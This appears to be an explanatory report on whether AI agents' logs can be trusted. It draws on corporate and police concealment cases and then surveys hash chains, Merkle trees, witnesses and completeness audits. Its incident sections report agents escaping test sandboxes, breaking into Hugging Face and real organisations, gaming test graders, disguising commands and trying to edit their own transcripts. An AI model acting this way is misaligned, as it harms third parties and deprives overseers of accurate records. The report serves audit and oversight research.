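Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years, partly because Cruise had investigated itself and published the findings. However, Cruise offered to cooperate only after learning of the government's investigation. It also agreed to pay the regulator a separate $1.5 million penalty, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty after failing to fully report crash involving pedestrian*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence.

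This is the clearest case of concealment here because Cruise admitted its intent, though it never withheld or altered the recording. A false report can still mislead an official who has the video but is too busy to watch it. NHTSA had its own copy from the first day, so it could check the report without asking Cruise for anything more.

### Tesla's missing crash data

The plaintiffs who sued Tesla over a fatal crash had no such copy. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

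Within about three minutes, the car had packed video and other sensor data into a single file, sent it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy, according to Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle news site that drew on the trial transcript. Electrek reports that police repeatedly tried to get the data. When Benavides's estate and Angulo sued, Tesla said it could not find the data.

The plaintiffs' lawyers took a forensic copy of the data on the car's Autopilot computer to greentheonly, a hacker known online for recovering data from damaged Teslas. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes The Washington Post's description of the meeting. Within minutes, the hacker found important data marked for deletion and confirmed that Tesla had received the crash file moments after the collision.

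Tesla's side said of the data, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," The Spokesman-Review reports. Electrek calls Tesla's conduct deception. Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the trial, did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data at first, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for related costs. Her finding leaves the question of intent open. When a large company says it lost track of a file, that may be true, or the company may be hiding the file.

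In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing partly that the evidence about the data had prejudiced its case and that the court should not have admitted it. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), which said Tesla was likely to appeal.

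The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's answer only because they had access to the car's computer, which still held traces of the file. If an office agent leaks a client's confidential document, the client will rarely have similar evidence. The agent usually runs on servers that belong to the operator or its suppliers, so the client's lawyers have no damaged machine to examine.

### Drafts that Axon's software did not keep

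Axon, which makes body cameras, also sells Draft One, an AI system that drafts police reports from the camera's audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, the audio uploads when the officer stops recording. The system then transcribes it, and the officer can ask for a draft five minutes after the recording ends.

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One using police records and the company's manuals. EFF found that the software saved neither its draft nor any edited version. The officer pasted the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. If an officer had generated several drafts, nobody could later check whether the software had interpreted the audio differently each time.

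According to *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that police have long saved only the final, approved report and not the edits along the way. The company added that every use of Draft One is recorded in an audit trail that nobody can alter, and that each report carries a disclaimer by default, which the police agency can customise.

Both accounts can be true, because the audit trail shows that an officer used the software but not what the software wrote. Suppose a report says that a man threatened an officer, and the recording contains no threat. A defence lawyer with the audio can show that the report is wrong. But nobody can establish whether the software invented the threat or the officer added it, so the officer can blame the software and the company can blame the officer.

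EFF argues that Draft One seems deliberately designed to avoid audits. The missing drafts make audits harder, but they don't prove that Axon intended this. Axon openly defended the design and pointed to an existing police practice, so the design is better described as a choice not to create a record than as concealment. But that practice developed when officers wrote their own drafts and could at least answer questions about them.

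### What Anthropic published and what its reviewers saw

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, read a fuller internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company's conclusion that the risk was low. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

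Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. It had also given the reviewers the unflattering examples, so it would be wrong to call this concealment. A developer may have good reasons not to publish such examples, for instance if they would teach others how to evade its monitoring. Still, people who read only the public version would have overestimated how well that monitoring worked. The reviewers' view was limited too, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, not the logs behind it.

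For a second review, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data as well as the internal report. The company could still redact non-public information, but METR could publicly say that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. When METR discloses a redaction, readers know the account is incomplete, though not what the company removed.

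A company can also fail to disclose an incident because it has not found it. In some cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026, after using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts.

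Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage of the search flagged. It found no further incidents as serious as the four. Anthropic reported the mistake itself, which suggests that the original count of three was an honest error. But staff found the error while preparing for an outside review, and without that review it might have gone uncorrected.

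In another case, an outside body ran the tests and reported the problem itself. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of its cybersecurity tests in nine of 43 runs. The model's actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). The institute did not need Anthropic to tell it what had happened. However, it was not a neutral observer, because it had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does as standard.

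### OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

The most extensive sharing of agent logs in these cases followed an attack on another company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for ways to cheat on the tests.

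Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. The attack had ended three days earlier. Hugging Face worked out what had happened from its own log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agents they were.

OpenAI did not know either, according to its technical report. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted its staff to unusual activity in the tests. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The two companies' records matched, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

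OpenAI therefore disclosed the incident one day after connecting its agents to the attack. But it had seen earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and take it offline |
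| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 29 July | Outside investigators begin work at OpenAI |
| 26 August | The investigators publish their report |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents had not realised how significant the agents' message board was. That explanation describes an error, and the published evidence gives no strong reason to doubt it. For weeks, OpenAI held logs of its agents' activity without understanding what they meant.

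The outside investigators were two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader one. They eventually had about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

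They also checked how complete the records were by taking a random sample of 100 messages and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Within five weeks of the attack, they had far more than New York's review board got in 19 months in the Trawick case.

The investigators' access was limited, though. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. The public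 got the report but not the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues also write that they knew they risked discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Police oversight agencies face political pressure of their own, but a government can give them a legal right to return, while investigators who come by invitation depend on the next company being willing to invite them.

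Unlike body cameras, the agents themselves had also tried to falsify the records. They researched ways to edit or delete their transcripts in order to fool the software that scored their tests. The investigators found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. All the examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use.

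An outsider who receives a large log also needs a trustworthy way to read it. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so the investigators could not read them all. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. When Hugging Face submitted its attack log to commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

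### Why OpenAI's disclosure was likely

OpenAI would have found it hard to keep quiet. Hugging Face, the victim, had announced the attack and gone to law enforcement. It had its own log, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. It also needed to know which credentials the agents had taken. The exact dates of the attack first became public through Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July, when other important dates were still missing.

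The incident was also easier to admit than deliberate wrongdoing would have been. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI says it wanted others to learn from the incident, and it invited the investigators back twice, which supports that claim. It may well have disclosed the attack without outside pressure, but we can't tell from this case what it would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

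### The cases that never come to light

Most of the gaps in these companies' accounts resemble something that police departments have done.

| Gap in the company's account | Closest police practice | Explanation the evidence best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise's report omitted the dragging | Giving an official account that the video contradicts | Concealment, which Cruise admitted |
| Tesla said it could not find the crash data | Telling investigators that no footage exists | Unsettled between error and concealment |
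| Draft One did not save its drafts | Sending officers out without cameras | A choice not to create a record |
| Anthropic's public report left out examples | Publishing an edited video | A choice not to publish |
| Anthropic's first search missed an incident | Failing to find badly labelled footage | Error |

In the Cruise, Tesla and Hugging Face cases, somebody outside the company had a recording, a computer or a log to check the company's account against. A gap is much less likely to be discovered when no outside record exists, so the known cases would tend to follow this pattern even if most gaps stayed hidden.

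When a company successfully conceals a log, researchers have no case to study. Disclosure without a dispute is nearly as hard to find, because if an operator gives a client the full log the day after a mistake and they agree on compensation, no court rules on it and no newspaper reports it. The few known cases of concealment could therefore be most of those that have occurred, or as few as one in a hundred.

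ProPublica avoided this problem with police footage by starting from an independent list of killings. Agent incidents have no such list, and they are easier to miss than killings. The client whose document an agent sent to the wrong address may never find out. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts comes closest to a full count for one company. But Anthropic chose the transcripts, designed the search and used its own model to judge the results. An outsider would need the same transcripts to check the results.

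## What can a tamper-evident log prove, and what can it not?

An outsider who obtained all of a company's transcripts would still want to know whether anyone had changed them. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since at least the 1990s, and their solutions are reliable and take little computing power. They make a log tamper-evident, which means that a reader can detect changes to the entries, but the methods don't prevent changes. They also protect only the entries that exist, so they can't reveal whether the harness recorded everything the agent did.

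### How a hash chain works

A hash has a fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash whether the input is a single word or a whole film. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

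Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry, H is the hash function, and the two bars join the data on either side end to end. Each hash depends on its own entry and the previous hash, so the last hash depends on every entry in the log.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function. Suppose the document agent in Zhao's invented case writes four entries, and a number stands for the content of each. Each new hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the entry's number, is divided by 997. The chain starts from an arbitrary value, here 5.

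| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash if entry 3 is changed to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the folder | 12 | 167 | 167 |
| 2. Emailed the outside lawyer | 45 | 237 | 237 |
| 3. Emailed the press | 78 | 446 | 413 |
| 4. Emailed the client | 33 | 898 | 872 |

For entry 3, 31 × 237 + 78 is 7,425, which leaves a remainder of 446.

Suppose someone at the firm wants to hide the email to the press and changes the recipient in entry 3 to the lawyer. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 413 where the log still has 446, and so knows that something has changed. If the editor also replaces 446 with 413, the mismatch moves to entry 4, whose hash should now be 872.

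But anyone who can write to the whole log can also recompute every hash from entry 3 onwards, making the new chain as consistent as the old one. An auditor who sees only the rewritten log can't tell that it was changed.

*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that design genomes, and the system's log has this weakness. The log has a hash chain, but in the current release the same administrators control both the log and the program that checks it, so they could rewrite the log and recompute the chain. They could also delete entries from the end. The remaining entries would still form a valid chain, so checking it would not reveal the deletion.

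The remedy is to give somebody else a checkpoint, which consists of the latest hash and the number of entries. If the client in the example holds a note with "four entries, 898", the client can detect a rewritten log that ends in 872 or a log with only three entries. The client can hold the checkpoint without seeing any of the entries.

A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. If the firm sends one every midnight, its staff have until midnight to rewrite that day's log. According to *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft technical standard (Mih, 2026), entries can be backdated undetected for as long as the interval between checkpoints plus the time the outside party takes to register one. The draft would also require operators who publish checkpoints to declare the interval between them in advance, so that a missing checkpoint is a warning.

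Frequent checkpoints cost very little. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a logging system for agents that placed a 32-byte checkpoint on a public blockchain after every 100 events. Checkpoints for 100,000 events cost $2.30, and logging each event took about 48 millionths of a second. The system detected every simulated edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. Yet *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed approaches to recording what agents do and found only two with any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records, and expense is unlikely to be the main reason there are so few.

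### Signatures and changing keys

An operator can sign its log with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature shows who vouched for the log, but the operator can still rewrite the log and sign it again. However, if the operator signed "four entries, 898" on Monday and "four entries, 872" on Tuesday, anyone who kept both signed statements can prove that it changed the log.

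*Auditable Agents* puts signed logs at the top of a four-level integrity scale, above logs with only a hash chain. An operator's self-signed log could therefore reach the top level, even though the operator could replace it without being detected if nobody outside had kept an earlier version.

Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) addresses a different threat, an attacker who breaks into the machine that keeps the log. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the method. Before logging starts, the machine shares a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, the machine uses the current key to compute a code that authenticates the chain so far, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key.

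Each entry's key is a hash of the previous key, and a hash can't be reversed. An attacker who breaks in after entry 1,000 finds the key for entry 1,001 but can't recover the earlier keys or forge codes for the first 1,000 entries. The trusted computer has the starting key, so it can compute all the later keys and check every code.

Schneier and Kelsey accept that nothing protects the entries written after a break-in, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. Cryptography can't stop the attacker from deleting the log either, and the trusted computer can notice the deletion only when the two machines next communicate. In a 2006 email that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey added that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

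A firm suspected of hiding what its agent did has controlled the machine since before the first log entry, so it could have kept a copy of every key. Keys that change over time are therefore better at protecting a firm's log from hackers or the agent than at protecting clients from the firm. Protection from the agent still matters, because some of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts.

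### Merkle trees and short proofs

To check a hash chain, an auditor has to go through all of it, which is slow for a long log and reveals every entry to the auditor. Crosby and Wallach solved this in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) with a log based on a Merkle tree. The computer hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash remains. This hash, called the root, serves as the checkpoint.

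With four entries, the computer hashes entries 1 and 2 together to get h₁₂, hashes 3 and 4 together to get h₃₄, and hashes those two together to get the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the firm gives the client an inclusion proof, which consists of h₄ (the hash of entry 4) and h₁₂, along with entry 3 itself. The client hashes entry 3, hashes the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, hashes h₁₂ with that, and compares the final hash with the root in the checkpoint.

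The proof for a log of four entries contains two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of about a million (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach report a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

Short proofs also help with confidentiality. The firm can show a client the entry about the client's own document, plus 20 hashes, without revealing anyone else's entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets only three keys.

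All of this depends on the firm handing over the entry. Nobody can reconstruct an email from its hash, so if the firm refuses to produce entry 3, the client can show that the firm committed to a log of a certain length but can't read the entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat access to the entries as a separate matter for the parties to arrange. A tamper-evident log therefore doesn't protect against an operator who withholds the record, as many police departments did.

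### How witnesses expose a log with two versions

An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to one version of the log, but an operator could keep several versions and show a different one to each reader. Crosby and Wallach designed their log for an untrusted operator, so they also needed a way to prove that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added at the end. They called this an incremental proof, though it is now usually called a consistency proof.

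Suppose the log had four entries yesterday, with the root R₄, and has eight today, with the root R₈. The root of a tree with eight entries is the hash of the roots of its two halves joined, so R₈ = H(R₄ ‖ h₅₋₈), where h₅₋₈ is the root of the four new entries. The firm sends h₅₋₈. An auditor who kept R₄ joins it to h₅₋₈, hashes the result and checks that this gives R₈. If anyone altered entry 3 overnight, the check fails. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes.

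The best-known logs of this kind record website certificates, the digital documents that let a browser confirm it has reached the right site. In a system called Certificate Transparency, the organisations that issue certificates enter them in public logs. Anyone can audit both the issuers and the logs, as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*.

Agent logs are usually too confidential to publish, but an outside party, called a witness, can keep checkpoints without seeing what is in the log. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log's operator sends the witness a new signed checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed, and a consistency proof linking the two. The witness checks the operator's signature, the old size against its own records, and the proof. If everything matches, it stores the new checkpoint and returns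 its own timestamped signature. Otherwise it refuses to sign, and it may keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct.

Suppose the firm shows a regulator the true log, with the email to the press, and shows the client the edited one. Each version passes every internal check. But if the regulator and the client both require a signature from the same witness, the firm cannot get both versions signed, because once the witness has signed one, no consistency proof can connect it to the other.

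A single witness might collude with the firm or go out of business, so readers may prefer to rely on several. They then have to demand signatures from enough of them. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of five signatures, the firm could show one version of the log to five witnesses and a different version to another five, and nobody would notice. If readers require ten signatures, any two groups of ten share at least five witnesses, so the firm would need at least five dishonest witnesses to get both versions signed.

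transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes an existing network of about that size, in which custodians run 15 small devices to witness public logs. One project designed all 15, so they are less independent than separately designed witnesses would be.

A witness sees only hashes, so it can't tell whether an entry is true. Mih's draft warns operators not to present a witness's signature as evidence that the entries are accurate. It also notes that a witness can't rule out a second log for which the operator never sent any checkpoints.

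### Integrity and completeness

Hash chains, signatures and witnesses protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since they were recorded. Completeness is a different property, meaning that everything that should have been recorded was recorded. People sometimes confuse the two terms. Mih's draft claims that a witnessed log can establish completeness, but it uses the word to mean only that nobody has removed an entry after it was recorded.

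Financial auditors have long tested separately whether the sales in a company's books really happened and whether the books contain every sale. To check for missing sales, the auditor has to start with evidence from outside the books, such as confirmations from customers, and look for the matching entries.

In Zhao's example, the firm hands an auditor the document agent's log for March, which records three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The log has a hash chain and a signature, and every check passes. But the mail gateway recorded four such emails from the agent's account.

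The fourth email may be missing from the log because the agent sent it by a route that its harness didn't log, or because the harness dropped the entry. A person may also have sent it from the same account. Or somebody may have deleted the entry and rebuilt the chain, which could have gone undetected because nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint. A checkpoint lodged outside the firm soon after the email was sent would have left little time for such a deletion, but it wouldn't have ruled out the other explanations.

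The authorization server has no permission on file for the fourth email either. But the auditor can't yet tell who sent it, so Zhao doesn't conclude that the agent broke the firm's policy. If the gateway had also recorded which program connected to it, the auditor might have been able to identify the sender.

### Zhao's proof that some claims can't be checked

Zhao's October 2026 paper turns this example into a small mathematical model. The claim under audit is that every action of a certain kind met a stated policy, such as "a person approved every external email in March". The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and can sign it. In the model, it may leave actions out but never invents any. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records.

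To check a claim, an auditor applies a rule to the available records, and the rule returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao calls a rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

The rest follows from the "same records" lemma. Suppose two different histories would have left exactly the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

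For instance, an agent might send two emails in March, both with approval. If it also sent a third without approval, and its harness never logged it, the log would be identical. An auditor who has only that log can't tell whether the third email was sent.

Zhao draws three corollaries from the lemma.

- **Coverage.** Suppose an extra action that breaks the policy could always have happened without changing any of the independent records the auditor reads. Then no sound rule can ever return "supported". This applies whenever the auditor reads nothing but the audited party's own log.
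- **Authorization.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, such as the recipient of an email. If the independent records don't show that approval for even one action, no sound rule can return "supported". A confirmation click that only the agent's own software recorded is not enough.
- **Integrity and completeness.** Where the coverage condition holds, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the audited party's entries can't make up for the missing record. The action that nobody logged changes neither the entries nor the checkpoints, so everything still verifies.

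It is easier to disprove a firm's claim that its agent sent no email without permission than to prove it. One recorded email disproves the claim if a complete log of permissions has none that covers it. An email log with gaps can therefore be enough to disprove the claim, although it can't prove it.

Nobody is likely to dispute the proofs, which are only a few lines long. The practical question is whether the coverage condition holds. If every external email must pass through a gateway that the audited party can't bypass, and the gateway's log is complete, then every external email is recorded and the auditor may be able to support the claim.

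Certificate Transparency, as Laurie and colleagues describe it, is meant to lead browsers to eventually reject any certificate that isn't in a log, which would effectively force issuers to log all of them. Zhao suggests a similar step for email, in which the gateway checks for a valid permission before it delivers anything. This works for actions that need someone else's cooperation, but an agent can delete a file on the firm's own drive without it.

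Zhao's standard is also very strict, because a sound rule must never be wrong. An auditor could accept a weaker standard. If an auditor obtains 50 randomly chosen emails from the recipients' own servers and finds all 50 in the agent's log, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that the log is missing fewer than 6 percent of such emails. That might satisfy a client who wants to know whether the log is generally reliable, but not one who is worried about a single leak.

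### A test of a hash chain against an outside ledger

*Hearsay*, the study that found no outside check in any of sixteen agent frameworks, also tested whether a hash chain would help. Dai and colleagues added one to the log that the coding harness aider keeps about itself. They then produced 28 runs with false logs, 14 that omitted something that had happened and 14 that included something that had not. The hash chain flagged none of them, because it detects only changes made after the log is written, and these logs were already false when the harness wrote them.

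The researchers detected all 28 by comparing the harness's log with a separate ledger. A program outside the harness wrote this ledger, recording every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Anything only in the ledger was an omission from the log, and anything only in the log was an addition or a change.

The researchers knew what was false in that test, so they moved on to tests closer to a real audit. They ran three harnesses with a different company's model and fixed in advance all the rules for comparing the records. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no false additions in the 84 unaltered logs, but it found that 15 of them lacked requests the model had made. Faults in SWE-agent, which nobody had tampered with, caused those omissions.

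On another set of logs, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions that the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 original logs. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and after the researchers added further exceptions, only one false alarm remained. An auditor working with an unfamiliar harness might therefore get many false alarms at first.

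Reading a log carefully is a much less reliable way to detect alterations than checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues gave AI models and panels of three people altered and unaltered logs, but not the ledger.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49 percent | 5 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 percent | 20 percent |
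| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 percent | 42 percent |
| Human panels, by majority | 37 percent | 10 percent |

Gemini flagged most of the altered logs, but it also flagged two in five of the genuine ones. The researchers chose alterations that were hard to spot, so readers might catch clumsier ones more often.

These experiments covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, but agents at work often run much longer. The researchers also assumed that whoever ran the ledger was honest. A firm that runs both the harness and the ledger could rewrite both, so its clients would still have to trust the firm.

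The model provider's copies of requests to the model can help with that problem, because an operator who rewrote the ledger couldn't change them. Dai and colleagues retrieved 708 of these copies, and every one matched the ledger exactly. This check works only while the provider still has the copies.

### What trusted hardware adds

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can hash the program and sign the result with a key held in the hardware. An outsider can then check that an unmodified copy of a particular logging program produced an entry, a process called attestation.

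An outside witness can expose changes that an operator makes after sending a checkpoint, but the operator can still make up an entry beforehand. With attestation, the logging program runs in protected hardware and writes the entry itself, so the operator has much less opportunity to do this. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore give attested records their highest grade for evidence, one above a log with an outside witness.

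Hardware can also help expose missing entries. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders with protected keys at five points: where an agent calls its model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to its memory or delegates a task. Each recorder numbers its entries in order. An auditor who receives entries 1, 2 and 4 can tell that entry 3 is missing, and the operator can't renumber the others without invalidating their signatures.

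Sequence numbers can reveal missing records only in channels that have a recorder. If the agent finds another way to send an email, the email gets no number and the sequence has no gap. The same is true if the operator runs a second copy of the agent on a computer without a recorder.

Outsiders must also trust the hardware. Crosby and Wallach note that the hardware's security depends on withstanding an attacker with complete physical access to the machine. The operator usually has such access, unless it rents the machine.

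An authentic record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a project that checked 3,413 public web addresses and hashed what it found. It excluded 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Protected hardware could still have produced a valid signature for the hash of each shortened page.

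Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that each important record come with a statement of its scope: whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out and why. An agent's log might come with a note that it covers every use of the email tool but no commands the agent typed into a terminal. The operator could lie in the note, but a client would at least have a specific statement to test and would know not to treat the log as evidence about the terminal.

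### A camera that was off

Police departments already protect video in a similar way. If the checksum of a New York officer's video still matches the one recorded at upload, nobody has altered the file since.

If an officer never pressed the button, there is no saved video to hash. Every file in a department's archive could pass the hash check even if officers had recorded only half of the encounters they were supposed to. By Zhao's third corollary, no checksum on the existing videos can show that an encounter is missing, even if an outside witness holds the checksums.

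Finding the missing encounters requires a record that doesn't come from the camera, such as a bystander's phone video, another officer's video or the dispatch system's list of calls. Chicago's police already match recordings to dispatch events, so they could use the same data to list the calls that have no recording. Some recordings would be missing for innocent reasons, such as a victim asking the officer to stop filming. The list would also omit any street stop that the officer never reported to dispatch.

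## Which outside parties could hold agent logs, and how would it work?

An outside party can hold anything from a 32-byte hash to every document an agent has read. If it holds less, it can leak less, but a client must rely more on the operator to find out what the agent did.

### What an outsider could hold

A witness that holds only hashes cannot give a client the log entry itself, so the operator can still refuse to share it or claim to have lost the file.

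An encrypted copy would survive such a loss. The operator's software encrypts each entry and sends it to an outside store, which can't read it and where the operator can't delete it. But if only the operator has the key, the operator can still refuse to decrypt the entries. One solution is to split the key among the operator, the client and an arbitrator so that any two of them can rebuild it.

Each key should also unlock as few log entries as possible. Agent Flight Recorder, the logging system that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested, has a separate key for each entry, but derives these keys from one key for the whole batch. If a court makes the operator hand over the batch key, the recipient can read the entire batch.

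A redacted copy is readable but incomplete. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that packs the record of an agent's run into a file an auditor can check offline, with secrets removed under a signed statement. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes keeping a hash of each removed value, along with the time of the removal and the policy behind it. If the original turns up later, anyone can check it against the hash. The operator still chooses what to remove, as police departments do when they edit video, but readers can see where it removed something.

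An outside party that holds the full log can search it without asking the operator, as Chicago's oversight investigators can search police footage. Holding the full log also means storing clients' confidential documents in a second place.

The operator's software writes the original entries for all of these copies, but a gateway can write an independent record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) argues that a separate recorder has no incentive to omit or alter entries. That is reasonable if the concern is the agent's conduct, but a client who distrusts the operator needs a gateway run by someone else, such as a bank. Even then, the gateway would record the payee and amount of a payment, but probably not the documents that led the agent to pay.

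People who may read a record don't all need the same parts of it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes showing developers detailed action histories, and showing auditors policy versions, permissions and overrides. A person affected by an action would see only that action, the stated reason for it, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy.

### Seven possible custodians

| Custodian | Powers it would probably have | Who would pay it | What it could miss |
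|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's separate team | Storing, searching and granting access | The operator | Anything managers tell it to ignore or delete |
| Model provider | Storing and searching its copy of requests to the model | The operator, as a customer | Whether an action succeeded; anything sent to another company's model |
| Paid witness | Keeping checkpoints, with no power over the entries | Usually the operator | Actions that the harness never logged |
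| Auditor | Searching and reading during an audit | Usually the operator | Records deleted before the audit or outside its scope |
| Insurer | Reading logs as a condition of cover | The operator, through premiums | Harm that leads to no claim |
| Regulator | Ordering retention, copying records and publishing findings | Taxpayers, or a levy on companies | Logs that a company deleted before receiving an order |
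| Investigator after an incident | Storing, searching and perhaps releasing what remains | A government, an insurer or the operator | Changes made before it arrived |

A separate team inside the company is the easiest option to set up, and no confidential material has to leave the company. The team can protect the log from the agent and from the staff who run the agent. But it reports to the same managers as those staff, so it offers little assurance to a client who suspects the whole company.

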